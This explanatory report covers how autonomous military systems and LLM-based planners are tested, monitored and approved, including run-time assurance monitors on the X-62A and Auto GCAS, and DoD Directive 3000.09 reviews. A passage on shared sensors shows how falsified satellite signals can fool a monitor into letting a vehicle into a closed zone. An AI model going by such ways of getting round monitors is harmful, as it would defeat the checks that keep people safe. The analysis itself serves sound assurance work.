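
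Much of it corresponds to the five goals of 2015, and for each method the guidebook lists drawbacks.

| Goal in 2015 | A related method in 2025 | A drawback on the guidebook's list |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that testers can check | Formal specifications | Expensive tools and expertise |
| Evidence at every level of design | Isolating safety-critical code | Needs a modular design and more money at the start |
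| Evidence that accumulates from test to test | Continuous testing | Contracts and policy do not always support it |
| Monitoring and recovery in operation | Run-time assurance | Safe limits are hard to define |
| Reusable assurance arguments | Assurance cases | Overall confidence is hard to calculate |

Continuous testing is meant for software that keeps changing. Normally, the developer, government testers and military users would test a system one after another. In continuous testing, they work as one team, test small parts from the start, rerun automated tests after each change and keep collecting data once the system is in service. For instance, if the patrol vehicle's camera software were retrained on wet roads, the dry-road tests would rerun automatically.

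Isolating code reduces how much testing developers have to repeat after a change. If they keep the software that enforces the vehicle's boundary separate from the software that plans its route, a change to the route planner needs only limited testing. This works only if the route planner can't interfere with the boundary software. If the two share a computer, a route planner that uses up its memory might still stop the boundary software from running in time.

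The guidebook also recommends instrumenting the system's reasoning, which Haugh and colleagues had called for in 2018. Tools inside the system record its sensor readings, its model of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. Testers can then tell whether a problem came from a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a broken sensor.

This is harder with learned software, where the record may be millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. The Department of Defense concedes that instrumentation may not make some AI components understandable, that the volume of data may overwhelm testers, and that the method currently lacks resources. Progress since 2018 therefore seems to have been slow.

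### The student challenge on trusted AI

The Pentagon's research office and the US Army recently sponsored a competition to try out such methods. The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a network of universities that does research for the Pentagon, ran it from summer 2024 to spring 2025. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (Saliba, 2025) describes the mission, a simulated minefield crossing. Drones surveyed the ground, an AI estimator and a human expert of varying reliability judged where the mines were, and ground vehicles cleared a path for troops.

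The organisers supplied the mine detectors as they were, so the teams had to design round their faults. In *Trusted AI SE*, Cornejo, Salado and colleagues, the University of Arizona's team, describe the problem as building a reliable intelligent system from unreliable components. One obvious answer is redundancy. If the AI misses 10 per cent of mines and the expert misses 20 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 2 per cent. But if deeply buried mines are hard for both, together they could miss as many as 10 per cent, in which case the expert adds nothing.

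Seven university teams entered and six reached the final heat, where the organisers added more difficult surroundings and lethal risks. Stevens Institute of Technology, for example, ran many randomised simulations, while the University of Virginia combined reinforcement learning, interpretable statistical methods and risk monitoring.

The public summaries contain no figures for how well any of this worked. Judges used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with twelve positively worded statements about the entries. The organisers dropped the highest and lowest scores, and counted only judges from the sponsors and industry to avoid academic bias. This is a sensible way to pick a winner, but it doesn't measure how many simulated soldiers got across. SERC's *Research Highlight* (2025) says that explicit trust requirements proved essential for all the teams. That may be true, but showing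 it would require a comparison with teams that had no such requirements. SERC lists trials with real operators, and methods for assessing how trust degrades and recovers, as work still to do.

### Language models in planning and control

Researchers are also testing large language models for military planning and for directing robots. Some of these uses fall outside the 2025 guidebook, which excludes decision aids that do not physically act. This excludes a program that drafts a plan for a headquarters, even if vehicles later carry out the plan.

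Writing a testable requirement for planning is difficult because two good plans can look quite different. *MA-Bench* (2026) covers mission analysis, the stage where a military staff works out what problem it has to solve. Planning experts wrote ten fictional scenarios, each with a packet of orders and information, and lists of points that a good answer should contain. A calibrated judge grades the answer against the list and separately records critical errors. The lists make grading more consistent, but with only ten scenarios, a model that made no critical errors could still make one in up to 26 per cent of similar cases, by the formula above.

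*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and reported severe gaps that earlier benchmarks had missed. Closed models systematically did better than open-source ones. This is awkward for armed forces, because open-source models are the ones they can inspect, run on their own computers and keep unchanged after testing.

Formal methods can check a plan even if nobody can verify the model that wrote it. In *As You Wish* (2026), a civilian example from farming, one language model writes a mission plan for a robot, and a second, without access to the first one's output, translates the mission into temporal logic. The model checker SPIN then tests the plan against the logic. This check would catch a plan that sends a patrol vehicle through a fuel store, provided the second model wrote the rule against it correctly. If the order was ambiguous and both models misread it in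 the same way, the faulty plan would pass.

Others test plans in simulated combat. In *IFPV* (2026), a set of language-model agents writes operational plans, and a simulated opponent predicts where the most important vehicles will go and directs its defences accordingly. The researchers report 19.4 per cent higher mission success and 41.7 per cent lower operating costs than when a language model wrote the plan in a single step. The opponent also suppressed the plans 31.8 per cent more than an ordinary rule-based one did, which suggests that it was a harder test. All these gains are relative to weak baselines in one simulator, so they do not show how the plans compare with those of an experienced staff or how they would fare against an enemy who behaves differently.

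Field tests give less favourable results. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports trials in which a language model planned missions for a drone and a ground robot working together. In one run, the ground robot covered 695 metres in about 40 minutes and was autonomous for 93 per cent of the run, with 19 user interactions, or roughly one every two minutes. On other occasions it failed to identify a kerb, and a safety operator had to take over when errors in the drone's map led the robot towards obstacles. The main bottleneck was judging where the robot could safely drive, but the language model was also poor at exploring without the drone's help. Most of these problems would not have appeared in a simulator with perfect perception.

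Many of the people who know these systems best have so far contributed more opinion than data. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with experts about software that can plan and act for itself within a headquarters. Interviews can help identify the problems testers should worry about, but not how often those problems occur.

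Model updates may be the hardest part of the problem. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that armed forces buy language models as finished components, cannot retrain them to correct a fault, and receive new versions when the vendor chooses. A team that has completed 2,995 failure-free trials would have to start again after an update, unless it could show that the change did not matter. Engineers can still control the interface between the model and the systems it acts on, and the paper proposes putting a monitor there.

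## Monitoring autonomous systems while they operate

Run-time assurance uses a monitor to check commands before a machine carries them out. The monitor can stay the same when the software behind those commands changes, which makes it useful for learned components and for models that a vendor updates without warning. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers need not repeat the safety verification each time they alter the monitored software. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in that software, and do not offer the monitor as a substitute.

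### From a proposed action to a takeover

On the patrol vehicle, the advanced controller is the software that interprets the camera images, picks a route and steers. Several times a second it proposes a command, such as holding a speed of 10 metres a second. The monitor predicts where that command would take the vehicle. If the vehicle could still stay within its limits afterwards, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise a simpler backup controller takes over, which might simply brake hard in a straight line. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but both can be far smaller than the route-planning software.

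A vehicle that is still within its limits may already be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour. The car is in what they call the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. The safe set is smaller, containing only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. Better brakes make the safe set larger.

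*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switching condition as a formula. Let *x* be the vehicle's current state, *u* the proposed command and *f*(*x*, *u*) the state that the monitor predicts one time step later. The vehicle carries out *u* if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in the safe set, and the backup's command otherwise.

### Stopping short of the fuel store

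Suppose the patrol vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards the closed zone round the fuel store. The monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow the vehicle by 4 m/s². If the monitor lets a command through, the vehicle covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres before the next check. Braking then takes 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres, so the vehicle needs 14.5 metres in all. If satellite navigation can be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor should let the vehicle carry on only when the measured distance is at least 17.5 metres. In general, the condition for continuing is

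*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

where *d* is the measured distance to the limit, *v* the speed, *t* the time between checks, *a* the braking and *e* the largest position error.

| Conditions | Travel before next check | Braking distance | Position error | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, exact position | 2 m | 12.5 m | 0 m | 14.5 m |
| With a position error | 2 m | 12.5 m | 3 m | 17.5 m |
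| One check a second | 10 m | 12.5 m | 3 m | 25.5 m |
| Wet road, braking at 2 m/s² | 2 m | 25 m | 3 m | 30 m |
| Ice, braking at 1 m/s² | 2 m | 50 m | 3 m | 55 m |
| Dry road at 20 m/s | 4 m | 50 m | 3 m | 57 m |

The formula assumes that the vehicle holds its speed until the next check and that the brakes respond at once. If the proposed command accelerates the vehicle at 2 m/s², the distance needed rises from 17.5 to about 18.6 metres. Each tenth of a second before the brakes respond adds another metre.

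Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real machine differs significantly from the model. If the monitor assumes a dry road and the road is wet, it may leave the vehicle only 12.5 metres to stop when the vehicle needs 25. The vehicle then enters the closed zone at about 7 m/s, even though the monitor has worked as designed. The designers could make the monitor always assume ice, but if the patrol road turns 20 metres short of the zone, the vehicle would have to approach the turn at no more than 5.6 m/s, even in summer.

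*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews alternatives to monitors that wait until the last moment and then switch controllers. Filters based on control barrier functions adjust commands as the machine nears a limit, but they can chatter (flip commands rapidly back and forth), and they have to solve an optimisation problem during operation. Blending mixes the two controllers' commands, which is hard to verify because control is always partly shifting between them. Reachability methods work out every state the machine could get into, which takes a lot of computing power. The paper recommends switching for machines with little computing power and little time, though switching is also the design it develops.

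### The US Air Force handbook

*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook written for the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California, describes run-time assurance as a "deterministic wrapper" around software that testers cannot exhaustively check. It recommends the technique mainly for safety, alongside mixed live and simulated tests, open software interfaces and substitute aircraft. Testers don't know beforehand what an autonomous aircraft will do, and an unexpected action is not necessarily wrong. With a trusted monitor in place, they can allow unexpected actions, push the software closer to the point where it fails, and fly new versions sooner.

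Livermore and Leonard list difficulties that cast doubt on their claim that a certified monitor balances freedom and safety "perfectly". The boundary of the safe set can have many dimensions, and the monitor must check it in real time. The line between safe and unsafe is often blurry. The recovery controller must also become more robust as tasks become more complicated. This threatens the technique's main advantage, because a controller that can rescue an aircraft from any situation may be nearly as hard to verify as the software it replaces.

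### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, provide unusually detailed results from one such monitor. They tested it in five flights in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16. Their monitor, Guardrails, blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, with *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*)

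Here *h* measures how much room the aircraft would have left if the backup took over now, and *β* sets how sharply Guardrails reacts. If *β* is 1, the backup supplies 5 per cent of the command at *h* = 3, 61 per cent at *h* = 0.5 and all of it when no room is left. A fighter cannot stop in mid-air, so the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

Guardrails monitored a human pilot in these flights. He tried to fly below 18,700 feet, above 22,700 feet, across a geofence (a boundary on the map) and outside acceleration limits of 0.2 and 4 g. Deliberately trying to break the limits is a sensible way to test a monitor, because a well-behaved controller might never trigger it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) includes a similar precaution in its plan for a hypothetical formation flight, where some tests replace the neural network with a scripted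 controller.

The researchers report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and geofence limits but exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than those in the model. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene rather far from the floor. The researchers could reduce the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to.

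The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch angle and angle of attack. This problem was perhaps the most instructive, because it shows that a machine can obey every limit in its monitor and still end up in danger if its designers left one out.

By the formula in the previous section, fourteen successes would at best put an upper bound of 19 per cent on the failure rate. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that sells this kind of safety technology, so a test by an outside team would be stronger evidence. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) provides evidence for a similar monitor over an AI pilot, but only from simulation, in which a neural network flew a detailed model of the X-62A.

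### Aircraft under AI control

AI agents have since flown the real aircraft against live targets. In April 2026 they carried out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The agents used readings from a real infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests used simulated target data. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) describes two programmes that month: HAVE HEAT for the intercepts and HAVE HOLIDAYS for other new equipment. HAVE HOLIDAYS included "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to the Air Force release in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

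Neither the company nor the Air Force says how many intercepts were attempted or how often the safety rules intervened. The 27 intercepts therefore show that the system can work, but not how reliably. Lockheed Martin supplied the AI agents and the sensor, so its account is not independent. More evidence may follow. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that tests have begun on other F-16s that the Air Force has modified for AI agents.

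Public accounts of the 2023 flights in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme have similar gaps. An AI agent flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with two safety pilots aboard, in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Defense One (2024) reports 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports 21 before the dogfights began. The programme manager would not say who won because the results are classified.

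Edwards Air Force Base reported that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. That is encouraging, but the aircraft also has automatic safety trips, and how often they activated would better indicate how close the AI came to its limits. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the trips let the team change an agent and fly it again within hours. Such quick changes were useful because, as DARPA reported, the first flights had revealed differences from simulation, though no major problems.

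### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The monitor with the best service record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is used on aircraft flown by human pilots. It entered service on American F-16s in 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it constantly calculates a recovery path and compares it with the highest ground ahead. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The patrol vehicle's monitor uses the same switching condition, but it brakes instead of climbing.

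Hobbs and colleagues describe one rescue from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The totals probably date from different times. AFRL also says that ground collisions cause 75 per cent of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of them, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The 98 per cent figure is a claim about what the system could do, and the rescue counts leave out the times it acted needlessly or too late. The US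 Navy evidently finds the record persuasive, since it will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than most monitors of autonomous systems because terrain doesn't move, pilots almost never intend to hit it, and climbing is nearly always a good response.

### Shared sensors

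AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on satellite navigation and a digital map of the terrain. If a monitor uses the same faulty readings as the controller, it can fail to detect the controller's mistakes. Suppose an opponent falsifies the patrol vehicle's satellite signals so that the vehicle appears 20 metres further from the fuel store than it is. When the monitor calculates that the vehicle is 17.5 metres from the closed zone, the vehicle is already 2.5 metres inside it.

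Livermore and Leonard suggest that run-time assurance adds a layer of defence against jamming and false signals. It can if the monitor has its own source of information, such as a cable buried along the boundary that the vehicle detects as it approaches. A second satellite receiver would help if the first broke down, but a false signal would probably deceive both.

### Missions with no safe place to stop

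Stopping is often a good backup for a ground vehicle or a small drone. Singletary and colleagues describe a quadrotor that used a blended monitor to stop from more than 100 km/h without crossing a geofence. Their fighter could only turn, and it would eventually have run out of fuel. Even the patrol vehicle isn't safe when stopped if it is under fire.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) points out that a spacecraft in "safe mode" may survive while its mission effectively stops. The paper favours smaller corrections, or a different controller when confidence in the first is low. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) likewise describes graded interventions that keep a spacecraft on its mission after an unsafe command.

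Self-driving cars have a milder form of the problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that most monitors check for collisions and road edges, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. For the patrol vehicle, such a monitor might reject a long detour that would leave too little battery to get back to the gate. However, giving a monitor more goals to protect makes it more like the planning software it was meant to supervise.

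### Many vehicles at once

Two vehicles that are each safe near a parked car may still hit each other. Suppose two patrol vehicles approach head-on at 10 m/s each, with perfect position readings but monitors that treat the other vehicle as stationary. When they are 14.5 metres apart, both monitors may let them continue. By the next check they are 10.5 metres apart but need a combined 25 metres to stop, so they collide at about 7.6 m/s each. To prevent this, the monitors would have had to account for both vehicles' motion and let them continue only if they were at least 29 metres apart.

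Collisions are harder to prevent in larger groups. The 17 vehicles under one operator at Jervis Bay formed 136 possible pairs, and a swerve that avoids one vehicle may lead into the path of another. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes how AFRL and its partners have combined Auto GCAS with a system that prevents mid-air collisions. Any such system must make assumptions about how the other vehicles will move. The plan for the hypothetical formation flight required safety only for "reasonable" manoeuvres by the lead aircraft, and an enemy has no reason to limit itself to those.

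### Rules that are not distances or speeds

The AI agents in the 2023 flights also had to follow what the Pentagon called ethical requirements, which included weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, according to DefenseScoop. A monitor can check rules like these if it has everyone's location, because engineers can express the rules as areas and lines on a map.

Proportionality is harder to monitor. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A sensor can't measure either the expected harm or the anticipated advantage, and the advantage can change within minutes. A monitor could block any attack for which the software's estimate of civilian deaths is more than two. But that might prevent a lawful strike on a launcher about to fire at a city, and allow an unlawful one on an unimportant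 lorry with a single civilian beside it. A commander might still want the cap as an outer limit, but someone would have to judge each attack that falls within it.

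## How the United States reviews and approves autonomous weapons

A monitor can keep an armed patrol vehicle within its limits, but someone still has to decide whether the vehicle should choose its own targets. In the United States, three senior Pentagon officials normally decide this before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three decides again before the armed forces use the weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out the procedure.

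Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the department replaced it in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

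### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a drone ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model would be autonomous.

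| Version of the patrol vehicle | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, chooses its own route | No | The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles |
| Armed, but a guard selects every target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Parked at the gate of an occupied base, fires by itself at a swarm of drones while a guard can stop it | No | Supervised defence against equipment is exempt |
| Jams the drones' radio links by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is exempt |
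| Dazzles intruders with a bright light by itself | Yes | That exemption does not extend to people |
| Fires by itself at people | Yes | No exemption applies |

A vehicle with a mode for choosing human targets needs approval even if guards rarely use that mode. Other classifications depend on tactics as well as hardware. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that its seeker will detect only the targets they chose. If they fired the same missile into a crowded harbour, it might hit a ship nobody had chosen.

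The exemption for defending bases assumes that an operator can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. If ten drones approach at 50 metres a second and the sensors detect them a kilometre away, the operator has 20 seconds, or two seconds per drone. He might be able to stop the gun if he noticed a friendly aircraft among them, but he could hardly check every target.

The armed service or agency that wants the weapon has to submit it for approval. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon will advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if asked. The directive calls for written records when a weapon qualifies for an exemption. Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the Pentagon should make clearer who decides whether a review is necessary. This seems a fair criticism, since a service in a hurry has an incentive to find its weapon exempt.

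The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. Some critics are more concerned about networks of software and weapons. One program might find a target, another rank it and a third assign a drone to attack it, although none of them would count as an autonomous weapon alone. CSIS wants the department to treat such a "kill chain" as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the present definitions instead of writing new ones.

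### The evidence for each approval

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. All three officials must approve the weapon at each stage.

Formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, so engineers can build early prototypes without senior approval. Fielding means operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

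| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance, including against enemy action |
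| Correcting faults | No separate check | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Use of AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials also check that the weapon is designed to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get instructions from an operator.

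None of these checks has a pass mark. The directive calls for testing to a standard that matches the harm an unintended attack could do. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. Suppose the armed vehicle completes 299 trials without firing at the wrong person, enough by the earlier formula to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. The officials might accept that result for a vehicle on an empty desert range, but they ought to reject it for one at a gate that 500 farm workers pass every day, because an error rate just below 1 per cent could still mean nearly five wrongful shootings a day.

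A single number for all weapons would therefore make little sense. But without published numbers, outsiders cannot tell how cautious the officials are or whether they treat similar weapons alike.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the senior review can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the armed service must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it.

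### Separate duties to test and to review the law

Developmental testing helps engineers find faults and check whether a system meets its specification. Engineers might drive the armed vehicle towards dummies in different clothes and count how often it mistakes a farm worker for a raider. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, the main subject of the 2025 testing guidebook.

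In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. Guards with normal training would use the vehicle while other soldiers tried to get past it. The armed services run most of these tests, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees them for the largest programmes. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the officials who buy weapons.

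This independent oversight doesn't cover every weapon. DOT&E approves operational test plans only for major acquisition programmes and others the department places under DOT&E oversight. It also has a seat on the working group but no vote on whether to approve a weapon. All autonomous weapons must be rigorously tested, but a small, cheap drone may never be evaluated independently.

The legal weapons review is separate from both kinds of testing. The armed service arranges it, and the Pentagon's General Counsel helps coordinate it if the weapon also needs senior approval.

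### Changes that require new approval

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Moving the armed vehicle from a remote air base to a port city would probably require one, but retraining its camera software on wet roads might not.

"Substantially" is hard to apply to learned software, because a little retraining can change its behaviour greatly. Because the rule refers to modified weapons, it is also unclear whether an unchanged vehicle needs new approval if an enemy learns to defeat it by attacking against the low sun. The directive does require the service to monitor for changes in operating conditions that call for more testing.

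Testers must also look for new "operating states" after a software update. Suppose the vehicle has four states: patrolling, tracking a person, waiting for a guard's permission and firing. Its designers permit only some moves between these states. An update that lets the vehicle go straight from tracking to firing adds one move, but it turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. DOT&E may order new operational tests of the whole system after such a change.

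### A smaller test office and an "AI-first" department

DOT&E now has fewer people to do this. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant or not required by law. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its duties under the directive are unchanged, but 46 people must cover ships, aircraft and missiles as well as autonomous weapons.

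In January 2026 a department memorandum called for an "AI-first" fighting force. The department's older policy on responsible AI still exists, but few staff work on it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six tenets that the department had issued in 2021. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow them. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

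The ten projects included surveillance and decision-making tools, and some were at an early stage, so the answers do not show that the department has broken the directive. But an autonomous weapon must have monitoring in place before it is fielded, so "don't know" would be an inadequate answer by then. The division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations, including one to address the staff shortage.

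The presidential memorandum of June 2026 instead calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A commander could have this kind of control over a weapon that selects every target itself. EPIC, a privacy group, calls the memorandum's promises on civil liberties lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI, rather than outside regulators. However, the White House also requires testing and verification, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for them. Whether the new policy weakens the review of weapons depends largely on the updated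 directive.

### Pressure for speed

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command remains a proposal. Vincent (2026) reported in December that officials were still working out its details (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

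The preparatory effort, Project Agincourt, could affect who tests autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects a small Pentagon office to lead developmental testing and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A separate Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. A unit that tests a weapon and must also deploy it quickly may be reluctant to fail it. DOT&E could correct for this, but only if it has enough staff to examine the results.

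Hegseth had already told the department to approve counter-drone equipment faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his memorandum of 28 September asks lawyers to finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also weigh the danger of delay and issue interim approvals when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy.

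Hegseth has a good case for speeding up legal and safety reviews, because a base without working defences may lose people while it waits for approval. But many counter-drone weapons are exempt from senior review, so these reviews are among the few checks they face. Ten days may be enough to review a familiar gun with better software, but it is much less likely to be enough for a new learned system, especially if lawyers have to ask for more test results.

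### What counts as human judgment

The directive requires all these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the phrase. A guard who approves each shot exercises judgment, but arguably so does a commander who checks that no farm workers are due and then lets the armed vehicle choose its own targets all night.

Some flexibility is necessary, because a rule that suits a patrol vehicle could make missile defence too slow. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought that the latest version of the directive had turned a vague review into a usable procedure, with a flowchart and a working group to guide officials. It also makes named office-holders responsible for each approval. Human Rights Watch nevertheless called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. The undefined phrase is a weakness because testers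 cannot check whether a system satisfies it, just as they could not check the requirement to respond sensibly to protesters.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would make the phrase more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Testers could check whether a weapon meets all of these requirements. The draft would also put the existing review into law and create a register of failures and near misses. It is not clear how much of this the final act will include.

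Pentagon officials have replied to such concerns by saying that a human is always "in the loop". One said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive itself maintains this. But the 2023 text does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human input. Another official said in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be accurate about current practice, but the same article reports that unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 states that the armed forces may come to need completely autonomous systems.

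### Four answers

The public can read the directive but can't see how officials apply it. Human Rights Watch notes that a 2019 Congressional Research Service report found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. The Department of Defense described itself as a "transparent global leader" in the field when it announced the new version in 2023 (*DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*). Nine months later, its officials still declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons they had reviewed or would review. The department could probably publish the yearly number of reviews, refusals and waivers without revealing any weapon's weaknesses.

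| Question | Answer under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | Three senior officials at each stage, unless the weapon is exempt or the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver |
| On what evidence? | Mainly designs and plans before development, then test results, operator training and a full legal review before fielding, with no numerical pass mark |
| What change triggers a new review? | A substantial change in algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures that takes a modified weapon beyond its earlier approval |
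| What does the department publish? | The rules, but no known list of the weapons it has reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted |

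## How the United Kingdom builds and reviews assurance cases

British engineers commonly use an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to explain why anyone should rely on a system, because test results alone don't explain this. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) similarly describes assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument so that decision-makers know how much confidence to place in a system. The ministry warns that without assurance, the armed forces may use a system before it is safe or wait so long that they miss valuable opportunities.

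### A case for a mine-hunting vehicle

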